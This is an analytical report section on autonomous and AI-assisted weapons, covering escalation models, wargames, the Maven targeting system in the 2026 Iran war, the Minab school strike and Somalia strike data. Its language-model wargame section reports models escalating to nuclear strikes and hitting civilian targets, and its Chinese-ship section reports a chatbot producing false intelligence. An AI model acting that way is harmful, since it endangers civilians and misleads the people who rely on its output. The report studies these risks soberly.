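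## Escalation faster than people can intervene

An attack on the wrong target can lead to many more deaths if the other side retaliates. People usually take minutes or hours to decide how to respond, and in that time somebody may discover that the attack was a mistake. If weapons on both sides respond automatically, they may exchange many more attacks before anyone discovers the mistake. Some writers call the worst case a "flash war". No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from wargames, computer simulations, a stock-market crash and a few narrow escapes.

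### How an exchange could grow

In a hypothetical example, two rival fleets are patrolling a strait. A false navigation signal sends a northern surveillance drone towards a southern ship, whose automatic defences mistake it for an attack drone and shoot it down. A northern loitering munition is programmed to attack any ship that fires on northern aircraft, so it dives at the southern ship and kills twelve sailors. Southern missile batteries then hit the northern ship that launched the munition. Only the first shot involved a misclassification; the later weapons identified their targets correctly and followed their rules. Both sides have lost sailors before either government hears about it, and each can truthfully say that the other fired on its ship.

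Suppose each attack provokes R automatic attacks in reply, on average, and each round of replies takes ten seconds. After n rounds, the expected number of attacks, including the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots + R^n$$

| Average replies per attack (illustrative) | After 30 seconds | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 32 | 387 |

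When a defect makes one army's weapons attack the wrong targets, the number of wrongful strikes grows in proportion to the time before someone halts them. But if each attack provokes more than one reply, the number of attacks grows exponentially, so a short delay matters much more. In practice, the time missiles take to arrive would slow the exchange, and it would eventually end as ships ran out of them.

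Requiring a person to approve each reply makes the rounds longer and probably lowers R, because people sometimes decide not to shoot back. Only one side needs to require approval to interrupt the exchange, though it may suffer losses while it waits. Escalation also depends on which replies are automatic. Shooting down an incoming missile gives the enemy little reason to retaliate, but destroying the ship that launched it gives them a strong one.

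Burgess Laird's RAND commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) describes other ways autonomous weapons could turn a crisis into a war. A government that fears losing within minutes may attack first. If one side reduces its attacks to leave room for negotiation, enemy weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity may attack harder.

Laird also imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. NATO wants only to push back an invasion, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same defences, so Moscow might conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it and use nuclear weapons while it still can. This could happen even if every weapon hit the right target, so a perfect classifier would not eliminate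 the risk of escalation. A full calculation of expected harm has to add some of that risk to the harm from correct strikes.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9% below the previous day's close, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already volatile market. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than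 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price steadied soon after trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The crash shows that programs can cause a disaster together even if each one works as its designers intended. Testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the problem. Armies face a harder problem than trading firms because they cannot test their weapons against the enemy's actual software.

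However, markets have several protections that wars lack. Every trade in the contract went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once, and two warring militaries have no such authority over them. Investors also had a reason to buy when prices became absurdly low, and their buying pushed prices back up. Unlike a missile strike, a trade can be cancelled afterward by the exchange. And a trader loses little during a five-second pause that applies to everyone, whereas a military that stops shooting may lose ships if its enemy continues.

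In one respect, the comparison with trading makes weapons look too dangerous. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved strangely, and these pauses made the crash worse because they left fewer buyers. A weapon that pauses when its data look strange helps to end an exchange of fire instead.

An army can also reduce the risk of rapid escalation by limiting its own weapons. It could require a person to renew a weapon's permission to attack after every two shots, or let weapons intercept missiles automatically but not attack the launchers. A limit that binds opposing armies is much harder to arrange, since neither can easily check what software the other has installed.

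### What people did in wargames

In 2020, the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a wargame about a future conflict between China and the United States and its allies. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves in the game.

In a wargame, the United States and Japan held a naval exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic. China only watched at first. Then, on the advice of an AI system, it used one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move puzzled the American players, and the blockade failed. China switched to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies then sank a crewed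 Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleet. When the game ended, the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

The moves that killed people in RAND's wargame seem to have been deliberate, although RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The allies decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and China chose to retaliate. The game is better evidence that people may misunderstand what a machine's action means, or assume that destroying an uncrewed ship will not provoke anyone.

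RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, as was mostly the case for the allies, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The drawback of the allies' more cautious arrangement was that China could largely determine when the conflict escalated. RAND described the work as exploratory. It was a single game with no comparison group, so it can suggest how escalation might happen but not how often.

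In wargames described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave different groups the same crisis but randomly varied whether the aircraft they lost had a pilot on board. Groups that lost a drone retaliated less forcefully. This finding fits a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes, then called them off at the last moment, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He also said that a pilot on board would have made a big difference.

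That benefit comes from having no crew, so an army can get it from remotely piloted drones while people still choose every target. But CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* argues that governments are more willing to escalate deliberately when their own people are not at risk, and that it is still unclear which actions against an uncrewed vehicle count as serious. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States protested that the seizure was unlawful. If losing a drone provokes half as much retaliation as losing a crewed vehicle, but governments risk drones three times as often, total retaliation rises by half.

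CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is the most sceptical of these studies. It objects that researchers had supported their warnings about AI and escalation with literature reviews and illustrative games, without testing them. In early 2023, CSIS gave 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups and gave each group different intelligence about the rival's AI capabilities. In the first round, players picked three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response.

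With only about 15 people in each group, however, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, while people made every decision for their own side, so it did not test what happens when weapons respond to each other. The players did worry that the rival's automated warning systems might wrongly classify extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack. CSIS doubts this would happen often, because a system trained on past crises would reflect how rare wars are. That reasoning is sound for software that estimates the probability of war, but it does not apply to a weapon with a fixed rule to return fire.

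### Crises played by language models

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models play the leaders of countries in a crisis. The best-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), tested five models. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often unpredictably, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its output included "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for one nuclear strike.

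Newer models do not necessarily show more restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model gave in. A reply in *War on the Rocks* suggests that the models escalated because of the objectives the game gave them. The runs for the reply specified no goals and let the models describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. According to the reply, these runs covered only three cases, a few times each, and cannot show which change mattered.

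*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models and measured which targets they attacked. All three chose some civilian targets, and average strikes on them ranged from 0.9 per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 for Llama 3.1. The models' tolerance for civilian casualties also rose during a crisis, from an average score of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

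These studies had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found broad agreement but also significant differences. In a Taiwan Strait wargame described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the people repeatedly escalated and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI tried to limit the confrontation.

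The simulations have little bearing on weapons that only recognise targets. A drone's classifier cannot decide to threaten a country or make peace. It can contribute to escalation only by misidentifying something or by following a rule people gave it about when to shoot. The simulations are more relevant to decision-support systems that recommend actions to commanders, which is the use Drinkall has in mind. They would also be relevant to weapons if an army let a general-purpose model direct a group of them and choose when to counterattack. Even then, the simulations could not provide a probability of war, because their results change with the model and the wording of the game.

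### Petrov and the Chinese ship

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

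Petrov used independent evidence and knowledge that the machine lacked, as a good supervisor of a weapon should. But he later said he had been far from certain, and another officer might have reported an attack. Even then, the officer's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. The case shows that a person can stop a catastrophic error, but we can't infer from it how reliably people do so. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet commanders had ordered a fighter pilot to shoot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

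The false report about a Chinese ship during the 2026 war with Iran is a more recent example of people both making and catching an error. CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) that the report had circulated across the US military that spring. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts, and its answer listed parts for a nuclear weapons program among the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other.

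Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of its four anonymous sources said that the episode "almost started a war", but boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to shooting. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

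Human control does not eliminate the risk of escalation, since people made the decisions at every step of this operation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. Still, the operation was slow enough for someone to check the report. If an autonomous weapon had received the same report as an order to attack, a better target classifier would not have helped, because the weapon would have correctly identified its target.

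The episode also shows that a promise of human control may guarantee little. In 2024, the United States and China made a narrow but clear statement that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi later discussed AI, China said the two countries should keep it "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. People were involved throughout the Chinese-ship episode, and someone who switches on an autonomous weapon is arguably involved in its decisions too. A useful agreement would have to specify which decisions need a person's approval and how much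 time that person must have.

### One chance in 10,000

Suppose that autonomous weapons save 100 lives a year compared with supervised ones, but add a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a war that kills a million people. The added risk costs 100 expected deaths a year, which cancels the whole gain. More generally, autonomy loses its advantage when

$$\text{added yearly chance of war} > \frac{\text{lives saved per year}}{\text{deaths in the war}}$$

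The same saving of 100 lives would be offset by a 1 in 100 chance of a war that kills 10,000 people, or a 1 in a million chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million. The risk of escalation, which no test reveals, may therefore matter more than errors in recognising trucks.

If autonomous weapons added a 1 in 10,000 chance of war each year, nobody could measure it. There would still be a 99.5% chance of getting through 50 years without such a war. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without such a war. Observing 100 pairs of rival countries would reduce this to 300 years, but only if the pairs were independent and their weapons and politics stayed the same. Researchers can run a wargame thousands of times, but the results depend on their assumptions about how governments and weapons behave.

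Breaking the probability into parts helps a little. Suppose the forces of two nuclear powers have 1,000 tense encounters a year, autonomous weapons add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken shot in each one, and 1 in 1,000 such shots leads to a major war. Multiplying these invented numbers gives an added chance of major war of 1 in 10,000 a year. Armies can count encounters and can partly test how often a weapon would shoot by mistake. The chance that a shot leads to war remains a guess, but whatever it is, halving either of the other two numbers halves the total.

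A tiny chance of an enormous loss should not decide the matter by itself, because it is too easy to invent one for either side. For example, someone could claim that supervised defences are so slow that they add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful surprise attack. Each such claim needs a chain of events that is plausible in the place where the weapon is used. An autonomous drone that hits the wrong truck on a front line where two armies have fought for years may kill innocent people but is unlikely to start a wider war, while one that hits a nuclear power's warship in peacetime might start one.

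The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects senior American officials to limit the use of autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. Not every government will be as cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Keeping autonomous weapons away from those forces could therefore reduce the danger on both sides.

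A military can also assess individual safeguards without knowing the total probability of war. Suppose it lets its ships intercept missiles automatically but requires a person to approve any attack on the launchers, and the delay causes two extra deaths a year. If the war it fears would kill a million people, the rule reduces expected deaths as long as it lowers the yearly chance of that war by more than 1 in 500,000.

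## How faster targeting changes the number of strikes

An error rate describes the average strike, but the harm a campaign does also depends on how many strikes there are:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{number of strikes} \times \text{average harm per strike}$$

If software halves the share of strikes that are wrongful but the army triples its strikes, the number of wrongful strikes rises by half. With the share halved, the number of wrongful strikes rises whenever the army more than doubles its strikes.

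The extra strikes may also be more likely to be wrongful than the first ones, because armies usually begin with the targets they know best. In an invented example, 2% of the 1,000 best-documented targets on an army's list are wrong, as are 8% of the next 2,000. If the army attacks only the first 1,000, it carries out 20 wrongful strikes. If software halves both error rates and the army attacks all 3,000, it carries out 90. The share of strikes that are wrongful rises from 2% to 3%, even though both error rates fell.

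Extra strikes can also prevent harm, for example by destroying a launcher that would have fired on a town. Under the earlier rule for when to fire, a strike with a 4% chance of being wrongful lowers expected harm only if the harm prevented by hitting a lawful target, minus the harm to bystanders, is more than 1/24 of the harm a wrongful strike would do. A missile launcher probably meets that threshold, but an empty barracks may not.

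### Why the number may rise or fall

Targeting software reduces the staff time each attack takes and finds targets that people overlook. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two farm labourers and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, better detection led to a wrongful strike that would not otherwise have happened.

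Governments may also use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger, so full autonomy adds protection mainly where jamming would otherwise force an army to send crews. Political attention also affects how readily governments use force. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

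Fully autonomous targeting removes the wait for human review, so only the supply of weapons and targets limits the number of strikes. Under human supervision, a commander can also reduce the wait by cutting the time for each review, as with the 20-second checks reported in Gaza. Supervision therefore limits the number of strikes only if someone makes sure that reviews aren't cut short.

There are also reasons to expect fewer strikes. An army with a fixed list of targets needs fewer weapons if each is more likely to hit, as with self-guiding drones. Faster attacks might also end a war sooner. For example, 300 strikes a day for 20 days is 6,000 strikes, while 100 a day for 100 days is 10,000. This reduction disappears if the enemy fights on or leaders respond to early success by adding new aims.

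### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known test of fast targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

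They used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. According to Klare, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask it for a list of, say, missile batteries, ranked by importance. It then suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

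Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. Supporting a strike can mean anything from suggesting the target to summarising a document about it. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

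It is also unclear how many of the strikes happened because of Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades. A large air force with such a list could presumably open a war with many strikes even without AI. Maven's speed may have mattered more in the following weeks, when commanders needed new targets.

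Newser reports that officials said people still approved every target. The campaign is therefore evidence about high-speed human-supervised targeting, not fully autonomous targeting. It shows that requiring human approval does not necessarily keep the number of strikes low.

The speed did not bring a quick victory. O'Connor found that nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is therefore not evidence that faster targeting saves lives by shortening wars. It doesn't rule this out either, because the war might have lasted even longer with slower targeting.

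### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International indicate that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

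In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168. Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that in September a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. This figure is probably the best available, because the mission had more time than the early reporters and answers to neither government.

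Most accounts of the Minab strike begin with outdated intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guards facility, and that Maven then recommended striking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes.

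People had chances to correct the record. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note was missed and the military's computer systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

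The military had also lost many of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a civilian-protection program in 2025, lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike.

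Others reject the emphasis on AI. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target list. The sources say that software comparing old and new satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts are largely compatible. People let a record go out of date, Maven apparently recommended a target based on it, and other people approved the strike. A fully autonomous weapon that relied on the same record would presumably have attacked the school too. Software that checked the record might have prevented the attack, but an army can use such software and still require human approval.

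The number of targets probably made the mistake more likely to go unnoticed, although no one has shown this. If one record in 100 is out of date and nobody rechecks any of them, 100 strikes hit one wrong site on average and 1,000 hit ten. Rechecking 1,000 targets for an hour each would occupy 125 analysts for an eight-hour day. But the school was reportedly on a list compiled before the war, so the military could have rechecked it without delaying any strikes.

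Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate from Minab. Even a rate of 1% would mean 130 wrongful strikes. The UN mission also examined a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and linked it to an American type of missile. The United States denies carrying out the strike.

### An unpublished inquiry and a few changes

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission thought the United States had meant to hit the building and had been reckless in failing to find out that it was a school.

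The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late November. The Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. In May, Central Command's commander said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, and in October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the review attributes the strike to outdated intelligence, staff cuts and reliance on Palantir's system, but outsiders cannot check how much weight it gives to each.

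Palantir has changed how Maven checks intelligence. Central Command also refilled a handful of posts dealing with civilian harm during the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences the choice of targets.

Hudson wants a stronger rule that would make the military suspend the system in similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The suspension would last until independent reviewers had examined the system's data and the approval process. This would limit how many strikes rely on the same bad records, but it would also let some lawful targets escape. Its value therefore depends on how quickly reviewers can work, and the Minab inquiry has taken months.

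### Somalia before and after Maven

A before-and-after comparison might show whether faster targeting increases total harm. Shabibi attempted one for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, together with The Intercept. Maven arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike and the ratios follow:

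| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 or more |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

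The rise in harm per strike is less certain. The shares in the last row correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the underlying share had not changed and the strikes were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The records are also uncertain. Airwars compiles them from official statements, local news and social media, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the material from before 2019. This change of collector in the middle of the second period might have affected how much harm was recorded. The two minimum death counts total 104, but an archived page of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. The study may have included strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility, or Airwars may have revised its records. A UN analysis cited by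 Horn Diplomat found only 14 "US supported" airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017, out of 74 by all forces.

One strike could also belong to the period either before or after Maven's arrival. Defense One (2019) reports that witnesses said a drone strike killed five civilians in the village of Illimey in early December 2017. If the study placed those deaths after Maven's arrival, moving them to the earlier period would lower the ratio of deaths from 3.2 to about 2.5. If it placed them before, moving them to the later period would raise the ratio to 4.2.

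### The looser rules of 2017

The main rival explanation is that American commanders received new orders. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". Under President Obama, American forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they seemed to threaten the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that the new directive allowed attacks on anyone the military considered a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. The Intercept adds that strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes.

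These changes could explain both results. A wider definition of a target permits more strikes, and a weaker requirement for certainty permits more harm per strike. The timing also fits, since nearly all of Trump's first year had passed before Maven reached Somalia. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in that year, more than three times as many as the year before.

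The later history also suggests that orders affect the number of strikes more than Maven does. Task & Purpose cites Airwars' figures of 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Biden's, a fall of about three quarters while Palantir kept improving Maven. The research organisation New America counted 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

Early versions of Maven may also have been too inaccurate to influence many strikes. According to The Intercept, Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. They may have worked better in Somalia, since developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there, according to Shabibi.

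The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role without knowing which strikes used it. It also writes, correctly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the same figures don't show that Maven failed to reduce it. If the looser rules alone would have led to 100 deaths, a total of 79 would mean that Maven saved lives, but if they would have led to 60, Maven may have added to the deaths.

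### Separating the tool from the orders

Airwars' dated records allow a first test of whether the looser rules alone caused the increase in strikes. Strikes averaged about 6.4 a month in the two years after Maven arrived. If the rules were the only cause and took effect at once, strikes should already have reached that rate in the eight or nine months between the new rules and Maven's arrival, and more than 50 of the 64 earlier strikes should fall within those months. If far fewer do, then the rules took effect gradually, something else contributed, such as Maven or the greater use of private contractors, or both.

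Because the directive covered only parts of the country, a second test could compare how the number of strikes changed after December 2017 inside and outside the designated areas. Maven could have affected strikes in both, but the looser rules applied only inside. There were too few strikes for either test to detect a small effect.

The Pentagon could estimate Maven's effect on strikes and civilian deaths much better from its own records. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether Maven or a person first found the target, which rules applied, who approved the attack and how long they took. They would also need the proposals that people rejected. If Maven reached different units at different times under the same rules, comparing those units would show whether strikes and civilian deaths rose when each one received it.

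An experiment could isolate part of the effect without any attacks. Researchers would have analysts search archived footage, give a random half of them access to Maven, and count how many targets each group proposed and how many were wrong. This would measure how many more targets analysts propose with Maven, but not whether commanders attack more targets when given longer lists.

Better data from Somalia are unlikely soon. US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes there so far in 2026, but *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

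## The two forms of targeting compared in three settings

A warship under missile attack, a jammed front line without civilians and an inhabited city differ in almost every term of the formula for expected harm. Estimating those terms shows where a supervisor reduces harm and which facts would reverse that conclusion. Most of the numbers have never been measured, so each value below is labeled. "Measured" values were counted in a war or a test, "inferred" values adapt such counts to other conditions, and "assumed" values are invented for illustration.

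### The inputs

The ship's automatic missile defence examines aircraft and missiles flying towards it. At the front, drones look for enemy vehicles, and the few non-targets are mostly the army's own vehicles, ambulances and the occasional civilian car. In the city, armed drones look for fighters among everyone in the street. The totals are deaths per 1,000 objects or people examined, with every death weighted equally and enemy soldiers killed lawfully left out.

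Each cell gives a central value, then a range.

| Input | Ship | Jammed front | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of lawful targets | 90% (1–99%), assumed | 95% (70–99%), assumed | 1% (0.1–50%), assumed |
| False alarms in ordinary use | 1% (0.005–10%), assumed | 10% (1–50%), inferred | 5% (1–30%), assumed |
| False alarms added by deception, in points | 1 (0–10), assumed | 2 (0–10), assumed | 1 (0–10), assumed |
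| False alarms added by shared faults, in points | 0.5 (0–5), assumed | 0.5 (0–5), assumed | 0.5 (0–5), assumed |
| Misses, including hidden targets | 5% (1–30%), assumed | 35% (10–60%), inferred | 40% (20–80%), assumed |
| False alarms the supervisor catches | 30% (0–60%), assumed | 60% (20–90%), inferred | 60% (0–90%), inferred |
| Lawful targets lost to review and delay | 10% (1–50%), assumed | 10% (5–30%), assumed | 20% (5–50%), assumed |
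| Engagements in which jamming cuts the link | None | 70% (0–90%), assumed | None, assumed |
| Deaths per wrongful strike | 10 (1.5–290), assumed, ends measured | 3 (1–10), assumed | 1.4 (1–10), inferred |
| Deaths per missed target | 5 (0–28), assumed, top measured | 0.2 (0–1), assumed | 0.5 (0–10), assumed |
| Bystander deaths per correct strike | 0, assumed | 0, assumed | 0.4 (0–3), inferred |
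| Extra deaths per wrongful strike from escalation | 0 (0–1,000), assumed | 0 (0–1), assumed | 0 (0–1), assumed |

None of the central values is measured, and the measured ends of the ranges come from single events or short campaigns. The two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003 carried three crew members in total, an average of 1.5 per aircraft, and the Vincennes killed 290 people. The Iraqi missile that got past a Patriot battery in 1991 killed 28. The lowest false-alarm rate for the ship is the Patriots' rate of about one shootdown per 20,000 friendly flights, though most of those flights never resembled a missile attack.

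For the front, the false-alarm rate comes from the model that misidentified 12% to 55% of the military vehicles in three Ukrainian videos. Many of those errors would not have led to an attack on the wrong side, so the central value is below that range. The miss rate comes from a small detector that missed 33% to 44% of targets in altered drone images.

The catch rates for the front and the city lie between the results of two experiments. In one, people resisted a robot's random contradictions about a third of the time. In the other, cadets resisted wrong advice about aircraft roughly nine times in ten. The ship's crew gets a lower rate because it has so little time. The city's figure for bystanders is close to the minimum of 0.39 to 0.52 civilian deaths per American strike in Somalia, which also counts people attacked by mistake.

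The shared-fault row assumes a 1% chance that every copy of the program has a defect that makes it misjudge half of all non-targets. On average, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The increase would be far larger if the defect were present, which matters later for choosing a rule.

### The totals

On the ship, 900 of the 1,000 approaching objects are missiles and 100 are not. The overall false-alarm rate is 2.5%, so the autonomous defence wrongly attacks 2.5 of the 100 harmless objects, killing 25 people. It also misses 45 missiles, which kill another 225, for a total of 250 deaths. A supervisor prevents 0.75 wrongful strikes, saving 7.5 lives, but the delay lets 85.5 more missiles through, which kill about 428 people.

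At the front, a supervised drone aborts when jamming cuts its link, so jamming and review together stop 88% of the wrongful strikes and 73% of the correct ones.

| Per 1,000 objects or people | Ship | Jammed front | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes, fully autonomous | 2.5 | 6.3 | 64 |
| Wrongful strikes, human-supervised | 1.8 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Missed targets, fully autonomous | 45 | 333 | 4 |
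| Missed targets, human-supervised | 131 | 783 | 5 |
| **Expected deaths, fully autonomous** | **250** | **85** | **94** |
| **Expected deaths, human-supervised** | **670** | **159** | **41** |
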